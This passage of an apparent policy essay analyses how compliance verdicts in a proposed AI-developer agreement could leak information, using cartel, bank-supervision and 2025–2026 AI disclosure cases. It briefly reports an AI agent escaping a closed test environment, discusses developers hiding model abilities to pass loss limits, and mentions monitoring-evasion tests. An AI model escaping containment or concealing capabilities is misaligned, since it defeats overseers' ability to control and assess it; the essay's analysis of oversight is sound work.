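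Accurate figures caused problems too. In June 1996, executives of the four plasterboard producers met in Versailles and disclosed their German sales for the previous year. According to Lafarge's representative, the market was about a third bigger than his company had thought. Gyproc's share was therefore smaller than it had believed, and the Lafarge representative recalled that his counterpart at Gyproc was upset to learn that the company was fourth instead of third. Gyproc was offered a share of about 10% but demanded more, citing the old agreement. Two years later, the shares that the four companies wanted still added up to 101%, and they could not agree who should accept less.

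By contrast, the two members of the cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical used in X-ray imaging products, divided customers between them during the 1990s without systematically exchanging sales data. Merck thought that each company had half of the world market, but its own share was around 65%. Its partner might have asked for more if it had known.

The two cases illustrate how a report can disturb an agreement by showing members where they rank. But two cases with different products and companies can't settle the matter, and Lafarge's representative denied that anyone at Versailles had discussed how to divide up the market. An EU court later confirmed that the plasterboard cartel had existed, according to a memo from the European Commission (2008), and largely upheld the decision against the graphite companies, as Agence Europe's *Decision of Commission condemning market agreements on special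 graphite is “largely” confirmed* (2005) reported.

### Why a total can be enough

Competition authorities have generally treated totals as much safer than individual companies' figures, because a total doesn't identify the company that cut its price. Awaya and Krishna challenge this reasoning by showing that a published total can sustain almost perfect collusion. Under the conditions they identify, collusion earns little without the total, because each company sees only its own sales and can't tell a rival's price cut from bad luck.

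Totals help because much of the variation in one company's sales can come from customers switching between companies, which cancels out in the total. Suppose four companies each sell about 100 units a month. Each company's sales normally vary by about 20, mostly because of switching, but the total varies by only about 5. One company then secretly cuts its price and gains 50 sales, 30 from its rivals and 20 from new customers. Each rival loses only 10 sales, which is within its normal variation, but the total rises from 400 to 420, four times its normal variation.

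Awaya (2019), in *Collusion and Information Exchange*, similarly argues that both individual and total sales figures can help companies collude under some circumstances.

The example works because individual ups and downs offset each other. That may not be true of AI developers' computing power, because developers all tend to expand when a new generation of chips arrives. A jump in the total could then mean that everyone's chips had come at once. Test results and safety incidents may also rise together when a new technique spreads. An intermediary could check past data for such shared movements before the developers agree to rely on a total.

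### A bid that partners couldn't see

Cartel members can also hide their next move from each other. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) studies building contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori who took turns winning public contracts. Before each auction, the contractors chose a winner, and the others submitted higher bids meant to lose. In the projects studied, the lowest losing bid usually exceeded the winning bid by only about 1% of the town's maximum price.

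In August 2006, the town auctioned a public housing project with a maximum price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the average for these firms. A partner that cheated could win a very large contract, so the organisers took unusual precautions. They had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win. Right after the town handed out the building plans, they collected them from the other four bidders and returned them only the day before the auction, which kept those bidders from estimating the cost. An intermediary normally gave out bidding instructions two days ahead, but this time he waited until the day of the auction. He then showed each of the four a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen. Nobody told them that Imakatsu would bid 630 million.

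Suppose the work costs 493 million yen, or three-quarters of the maximum price. A partner that knows the bid is 630 million can offer just under that and make a profit of almost 137 million. If it knows only that the bid is between 560 and 700 million, with every amount equally likely, its best offer is about 597 million. That offer wins 74% of the time and earns 77 million on average, so keeping the exact bid secret reduces the expected profit from undercutting it by almost half.

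For this to work, the other members must also be able to detect a failed attempt to cheat. Kumatori published every bid after each auction, so the cartel would have detected a partner that tried to undercut Imakatsu but guessed too high. Kawai and colleagues show that if the town had published only the winning bid, the cartel would have gained nothing from keeping that bid secret beforehand, because a failed attempt would have gone unnoticed.

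AI developers could apply the same combination by agreeing to keep each developer's exact capability level private and requiring inspectors to report any secret training run they find, even if it produced nothing useful. Keeping capability levels private makes it harder to judge how large a secret run would have to be. A binary verdict on whether a developer trained above the limit reports violations without revealing exact capability levels. A verdict based only on the strength of finished models would not reveal failed attempts.

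Kawai and colleagues estimate that hiding the winning bid could raise the cartel's profits by about 56%. The court documents describe the secret bid in only one auction, and the estimate comes from a model fitted to the town's data. It also depends on how common very large projects are. In the fitted distribution, about one project in 20 exceeds 211 million yen, the size above which openly announced bids start to cost the cartel money in the model. Only one of the 63 projects in the data used for the model was that large.

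A bidder who cheated in Kumatori would have gained one contract, and the others could have punished them at the next auction. Graphite, copper and plasterboard producers could also punish cheating later, since three months of secret overselling by a rival did not put them out of business. These cartels could therefore tolerate coarse or quarterly figures. AI developers might not be able to, if one secret training run could produce a lasting lead.

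### Stress tests

Cartel records contain a lot of detail about what competitors agreed to reveal but little about what they inferred from it. Bank supervision provides better evidence about inference, because investors trade on what supervisors publish and economists can study the prices. Unlike cartel members, though, investors have made no promises to each other, so this evidence can show what a disclosure leaks but not whether it leads to retaliation.

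A stress test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, after a hypothetical severe recession. In May 2009, the Federal Reserve published results for each of the 19 largest US banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. Investors would therefore have learned little from a list of passes and fails alone.

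The Federal Reserve has changed its approach several times since then. In 2011, it reviewed the banks' plans for paying dividends and buying back shares but published no results for individual banks. Investors could still see which banks then raised their dividends. From 2012, the Federal Reserve published figures as well as a verdict on whether it objected to each bank's plan.

In March 2014, the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan because of weaknesses in the bank's planning process, although its capital stayed above the required minimum in the stress test. The shares fell by about 5% the next day. Investors learned something from the verdict that they had not learned from the figures, because it combined the test result with a judgment about management that outsiders could not calculate.

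The Federal Reserve stopped making objections of this kind for most large banks in 2019. In 2020, it replaced the remaining pass-or-fail test of capital with the stress capital buffer, a requirement that depends on each bank's losses in the test. It publishes each bank's buffer, which is at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that does slightly worse in the test now has to hold slightly more capital, whereas before it might have failed. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment before using them, which would help banks understand their results but could also help them prepare for the test.

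Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, measured how far share prices moved in either direction when stress test results came out, since good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average. Prices moved more than usual and trading increased, especially for riskier banks. This suggests that researchers could measure a leak from AI verdicts, at least for companies with publicly traded shares, by looking for unusual movements in the share prices of both the company that received the verdict and its competitors.

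### When full disclosure does harm

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) explains why a regulator might not want to publish everything. Its argument goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who pointed out that people can't insure each other against a risk once they know who will suffer from it.

Suppose four banks hold assets worth 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and each has to sell its assets for at least 1 to survive. If nobody knows which bank holds which assets, investors pay the average of 1.1 and all four survive. If the regulator publishes the values, the two weak banks fail.

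Now suppose times are worse, and the assets are worth 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The average is 0.95, so if the regulator discloses nothing, no bank can raise enough money. If it publishes every value, two banks survive. If it gives a pass to the best three without distinguishing between them, investors pay 1.1 for each and all three survive. A binary report with the right threshold therefore saves more banks than either silence or full disclosure.

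This example assumes that banks know no more about their assets than investors do. A bank that knows its assets are worth 1.4 may refuse to sell them for 1.1. Goldstein and Leitner show that the regulator may then need a more complicated rule that uses several grades or even gives some weaker banks better grades than stronger ones.

Only part of this applies to AI developers, because they don't insure each other as banks and investors do. A pass that covers strong and weak developers alike does protect those close to the limit from the reaction that an exact score might provoke. But the regulator in the example saves a bank worth 0.8 by giving it the same grade as sound banks. An inspector who tried to preserve an agreement by passing a developer that was over the limit would defeat the purpose of the check.

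### Ratings that outsiders aren't supposed to know

US supervisors also give every bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, an acronym for the six things it covers, which include capital, management and earnings. Banks may not disclose their ratings to the public.

Some of what examiners find reaches investors even though they never see the rating. Berger and Davies (1998), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, studied share prices around examinations and found signs that downgrades revealed unfavourable private information. They suggest that managers had usually publicised good news already, but that examinations forced them to disclose bad news. For example, a bank may have to set aside more money for bad loans after an examination, and investors see that in its accounts.

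Bond investors seem to learn slowly what bank examiners find. In *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001) found that examinations produced useful information about a bank's future condition that bond prices didn't yet reflect, and that prices later moved in the direction the examinations indicated. Keeping exam results confidential therefore delayed the leak to investors more than it prevented it.

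A very poor rating is harder to hide because it normally leads to a formal enforcement order, and US law has required supervisors to publish most such orders since 1989. Investors who see an order can infer that the bank's rating is probably a 4 or a 5. The public can therefore tell roughly whether a bank passed or failed, but not its exact rating on the confidential five-point scale.

An AI intermediary might likewise keep a detailed rating private and publish only whether it had ordered a developer to fix something. Competitors would probably learn more than that over time, from delayed product launches or sudden hiring in a safety team. The bank studies suggest they would learn bad news this way more often than good news, because developers would announce good news themselves.

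### Borrowers named two years later

Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window worry that others will take this as a sign of trouble, a problem economists call stigma. Before 2010, banks avoided the window even though the Federal Reserve normally kept borrowers' names secret.

*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) measures how much banks would pay to avoid borrowing at the Federal Reserve's discount window. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve also auctioned similar loans to many banks at once, and banks often bid higher interest rates than the window charged. The average premium was about 0.44 percentage points, rising to 1.26 after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

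One likely reason is that a bank reveals less about itself by borrowing alongside many others than by going to the window alone. An AI developer that has to request an inspection before a large training run would stand out in the same way, unless the inspector handled many requests together. The premium also shows that organisations will pay substantially more to avoid sending a signal, even when nobody publishes its exact content.

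Borrowers' names were never completely secret, because the Federal Reserve publishes its balance sheet every week, including figures for each of its 12 regional Reserve Banks. If lending in one region jumps by $20 billion in a week and only one bank there is large enough to need that much, anyone who follows the figures can guess the borrower. If the region has several large banks, the guess is less certain, but rumours about one of them may be enough to identify it. A total for six AI developers could expose a developer in the same way if only one or two of them could plausibly have caused a change.

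The Dodd–Frank Act, passed in July 2010, requires the Federal Reserve to name borrowers after about two years. The stigma of borrowing existed before then, so delayed publication can't have been its original cause, though it may have added to it.

Two earlier disclosures suggest that the length of the delay matters. In August 1932, newspapers published the names of banks that had recently borrowed from a government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that deposits at these banks fell by 5–7% more than at borrowers whose names stayed secret. In 2011, court rulings forced the Federal Reserve to release the names of banks that had used the discount window during the 2007–2008 crisis. *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2018) found that this lowered the banks' cost of raising money. By then,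 investors could see that the borrowers had survived. The banks also began to hold more cash and similar assets, perhaps to avoid needing to borrow again.

The two episodes differ in much more than the delay, since deposit insurance didn't exist in 1932 and the worst of the later crisis was over by 2011. Even so, they fit the idea that old news about a temporary problem does little harm. The Federal Reserve can wait two years to publish because it sees every loan immediately and can act without help from the people who later read the list. In an AI agreement that relies on rivals to retaliate, the rivals waiting for the report are also the ones who have to respond to a breach.

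## Observation: what AI developers' own disclosures gave away

AI developers don't yet send each other compliance verdicts, so nobody can observe how a rival reacts to one. But in 2025 and 2026 developers published a good deal about their own models, and outsiders wrote down what they concluded from it. Those conclusions concern the same facts a verdict might leak, such as how strong a company's unreleased models are and how fast they are improving.

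### Two companies publish their loss curves

The most revealing disclosure came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

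Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this average is the same thing as the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Lower is better. The loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

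Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed milestone. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

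Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. The table shows some of the values from both companies, mostly taken from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

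| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
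| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's models don't necessarily predict text better just because their losses look far lower. Each company measured its own models on its own code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The Japanese news site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that Kaplan therefore accepts comparisons of the slopes but not of the levels.

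Even the slopes aren't directly comparable, because a fall of 0.01 is a bigger change on Anthropic's scale than on OpenAI's. Using percentages roughly corrects for this. OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to its unreleased November model. Anthropic's fell by the same percentage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after GPT-4o, to its own unreleased November model. A competitor could conclude that the two companies' pretraining has improved at about the same pace since mid-2024, but it couldn't be sure, because some text is inherently unpredictable and the lowest possible loss may differ between the two sets of code.

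### What outsiders worked out from the curves

Outsiders took two days to publish a detailed analysis of OpenAI's pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fit two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

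Anyone can use that slope to estimate when OpenAI's next models will arrive. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year from 0.732 in November, it will reach 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March, dates that OpenAI did not announce. The same slope puts the unreleased model about ten weeks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

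The curve also gave away information about OpenAI's research direction. Raschka took OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still produces gains, though many people had suspected it was running out of them. Mowshowitz (2026) went through the curve model by model in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. This would be useful to a rival deciding how to divide its budget between pretraining and the later stages.

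Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against computing power, but OpenAI didn't publish that. Without it, a rival can see that OpenAI's pretraining improved but not whether the company had better ideas or used more computing power.

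Anthropic's chart revealed more about its unreleased models because it included their capability scores. Kaplan also confirmed that the one with the lowest loss is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest public model. How many months ahead that puts it depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, estimates that frontier scores have risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would make the lead five and a half months. But Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that rate the lead would be only two months.

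Competitors therefore learned the capability level of Anthropic's best internal model, to one decimal place, from Anthropic itself.

### What a pass or fail would have shown instead

Suppose an intermediary had checked the same models against a common limit and published only the result. A lower loss means a stronger model, so a developer passes if its best model's loss is above the limit.

With a limit of 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, every model on OpenAI's chart would have passed. Rivals would have seen only a pass for each model, from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased one, and would not have learned of the sevenfold acceleration. Suppose a rival had considered 16 values equally likely for the loss of OpenAI's best model, from 0.65 to 0.80 in steps of 0.01. A pass would have ruled out the five values below 0.70, which is 0.54 bits of information. The published figure, rounded to 0.73, gives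 the rival 4 bits.

A limit of 0.75 would have been more revealing, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed and the unreleased model would have failed. Any rival that already knew Astra had passed would have learned from the failure that OpenAI had a stronger model it had not released. The chart gave away more than that, but the existence of a stronger model is what a company that hasn't announced it would most like to hide.

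A pass would also have hidden much of what the parties to an agreement need to know. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. At Epoch AI's rate of 15 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 18 months of progress, and a verdict on loss would have shown none of it. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses, but their scores are 10.5 points apart.

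With a limit of 0.89, the verdict would even have been misleading about which model was stronger. GPT-4.5 would have failed, while o3, which scores 12 points higher, would have passed. A rival that knew a developer had one of OpenAI's four models, and thought each equally likely, would put the chance that it was one of the two strongest, o1 or o3, at 50%. A pass would raise that to 67%.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's general point that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. If a developer fails a compliance check, rivals can infer that its model is at least fairly strong. A pass is supposed to reassure them, but it doesn't rule out a much stronger model. A pass therefore leaks little about a developer, but mainly because it is weak evidence of what the developer can do.

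Developers could also cheat by making their loss look worse. Kaplan points out that this would barely hurt a company's business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, since it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues think that to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the company's training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. The intermediary would therefore need to see some of a developer's most valuable secrets to issue a meaningful one-word verdict.

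Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily assemble one shared dataset for testing every company's models. That would make the limit fairer, but it would also remove the main protection companies now have when they publish their losses, because anyone could then rank the companies by the level of their losses.

Kaplan would prefer to combine loss with a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Verdicts on all of these would reassure rivals more than a verdict on loss alone, but would also leak more information. A related proposal from Amodei would bar companies from using a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after its training ends. If an inspector certified on a given day that a company was observing the waiting period, that would reveal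 roughly when training finished.

The argument over which measure to use has probably leaked more than compliance verdicts under any of the measures would have. To show what was wrong with a loss limit, Kaplan published the curve, the capability scores and the results of Anthropic's automated alignment audits. In those audits, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. Developers negotiating a limit in private would also be tempted to support their position with internal data, which they would be showing directly to their competitors.

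### Safety levels announced before anyone was sure

A company's announcement that it has switched on stronger safeguards is closer to a yes-or-no report. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which includes stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All its earlier models had used the weaker ASL-2 protections.

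Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, so rivals could not tell from the protections alone whether the model could help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic's policy requires them if a model reaches the capability threshold or if the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic can also choose to apply them early.

Switching on safeguards before a model is known to need them can greatly reduce how much the announcement reveals. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is over the threshold. If the company switched on the safeguards only for models over the threshold, the announcement would raise the rival's estimate to 100%. If it also switched them on for half of the models below the threshold, the estimate would rise only to 46%. Anthropic's stated reason for acting early was to test and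 refine the protections before it needed them.

Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for even stronger protections, which amounts to a passing verdict at the next threshold up. The announcement therefore gave rivals an upper bound on the model's dangerous capabilities, but only a hint of a lower bound.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that models in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began preparing the new standard for its next releases. A rival that took this seriously could have guessed that Anthropic expected its next large model to be noticeably better at biology or chemistry.

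OpenAI has given similar warnings. In a June 2025 post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. Four weeks later it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that designation. At least in hindsight, both warnings look like signs of what the company had in testing. Such warnings give the public time to prepare, but it would be hard to avoid giving competitors that time too.

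How much anyone should infer from a threshold announcement also depends on whether companies apply their rules literally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model has crossed if it is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic has already reworded some of its thresholds. A rival that shares this view will treat an announcement as evidence of how worried the company is, which is related to, but not the same as, what the model can do.

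### A withdrawal without an explanation

Governments can also produce such signals. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

To outsiders, this looked like a fail followed by a pass 19 days later. A competitor could infer that officials considered the models a security concern, but could not tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic had changed the models, the government had changed its mind, or the two had reached some other arrangement. Because the models were already on the market, competitors could have tested them before the order, so they probably learned little about capability from it. They learned more about how the government was likely to treat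 their own next release.

If an unreleased model failed a compliance check, rivals would have no product to test, and they might first learn of the model from the intervention.

### A risk report that came out a month late

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages with its accompanying documents and describes the situation as of 15 July. It is a real example of a detailed, delayed report, although the delay is only about a month.

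The report disclosed two unreleased Anthropic models. It described Model 1 as broadly similar to two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2, meant only for internal use, was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

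Mowshowitz drew several conclusions that the report doesn't state. He thought that Model 2 was probably the best model in the world, and that for Anthropic's internal purposes it was several releases ahead. The report disclosed a small gain on the general index and a large gain on the research test, from which he reasonably guessed that the company had built the model for research and had not bothered with other skills. He also listed possible reasons for keeping it private, including that it was too dangerous to release or would speed up competitors.

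A month's delay protects a score only while rivals don't know how fast scores are rising. Between August and November 2026, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rose by an average of 3.5 points a month. At that pace, a month-old score understates the company's position by more than twice the 1.5-point lead the report disclosed. But Anthropic published the figures for the pace in December, so rivals can correct for the delay. The delay does little to protect the guess about Model 2's purpose, which hardly loses value in a month.

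METR's work for developers is the closest thing to the intermediary that this kind of agreement needs. Its staff see confidential evidence and publish conclusions from it, sometimes with redactions. In November 2026, while people were urging Anthropic to match OpenAI's disclosure, Mowshowitz quoted the commentator Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained the company's loss figures. Calvin had no inside information, but he reasoned that METR had been studying how fast AI research was accelerating and that anyone studying this would naturally ask for those figures.

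This leak about what the intermediary looked at is fairly mild, because Calvin could guess what kind of number was missing but not its value. But it made Anthropic's silence harder to explain, since the company couldn't easily claim that it had no such figures. Anthropic published them a few days later.

### Notices required by law

So far, AI developers have mostly chosen what to disclose. Laws in Europe and California require some disclosures, and both use computing power as a trigger for those requirements.

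Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can know this before training ends. A notice could therefore reveal an unfinished model. But the notice goes to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets. Rivals are supposed to see only a list of models with "systemic risk", which the Commission must publish and keep up to date.

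California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It separates what the public sees from what the state sees:

| What the company must report | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new frontier model | By the time the company releases it | Everyone, though the company may redact trade secrets |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the Office in writing | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
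| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

The quarterly summaries, which come only from the largest developers, cover much the same topics as Anthropic's risk report, but California exempts them from its public records law. A company that redacts a public report has to describe the kind of material it removed and give its reasons, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, so readers learn which topics the company is keeping secret. From 2027 the Office must also publish a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents, but so few developers are large enough to be covered that an industry insider may be able to tell which of them were involved in some incidents.

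A regular schedule like California's reveals less about training dates than the European rule does, because the summaries are due whether or not there is a new model. But the European rule lets the European Commission react to a large training run while it is still under way.

On the day Kaplan published his article, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. This was an unplanned test of how much a compute threshold can reveal, because Anthropic had in effect announced that most of its models would pass a check against a ceiling set at California's threshold.

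Because anyone could already use the models, the pass revealed little about their capability, but it revealed a good deal about Anthropic's efficiency. McCandlish said that people tended to overestimate how much computing power the models had needed. A rival that had thought a leading Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations now knew that Anthropic could get the same result with at most a third of that. If the rival had seen only a 20% chance that the figure was under 10²⁶, the pass gave it 2.3 bits of information, several times as much as a pass that everyone expects.

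The two laws' thresholds together reveal more than either does alone. If one of these models is on the European list because of the computing power used to train it, its training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A rival then knows the figure to within a factor of ten, although neither law was designed to produce that estimate.

McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the case for the thresholds themselves. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single model. A verdict on computing power would then not reduce uncertainty about a rival's capabilities, just as a verdict on loss would not have revealed the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the legal threshold for large developers should fall to 10²⁵ operations.

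### Announced pauses and what rivals did next

Two announcements at the end of November 2026 concerned training dates. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

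OpenAI's news was about two months old, so competitors could do little with it. Anthropic's announcement was about its future plans. On the day it came out, a rival could work out that Anthropic would not start its next big run before about 11 January 2027, and could plan its own launch around that date. If developers ever promise each other to pause, an immediate verdict on whether they kept the promise would leak future plans, as Anthropic's announcement did, while a delayed verdict would leak older information that is less useful to competitors, as OpenAI's did.

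No study has yet measured how rivals respond to disclosures like these, and the public record isn't enough to tell whether any rival took advantage of them. The most visible reaction was friendly. Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI, and Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind. This fits the laboratory finding that players share information to show that they want to cooperate. It also fits the idea that staying silent becomes embarrassing once others have disclosed, since Mowshowitz and others had been calling on Anthropic to follow. By early December, people were making the same demand of Google.

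But the developers chose what to disclose and when. OpenAI published its losses just as they had begun to fall quickly, and Anthropic's chart ended with a model well ahead of anything on the market. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which favors Claude in the comparison. A company whose progress had stalled would have had less reason to take part. These cases are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can infer from good news than of what would happen if an inspector announced a fail.

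The companies' private responses are even harder to see. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eight days after OpenAI's curve appeared, but it cited the risk of AI improving itself without human oversight and may well have made the decision earlier. If OpenAI's figures had instead persuaded a competitor to bring a training run forward, that company would have had strong reasons not to say so.
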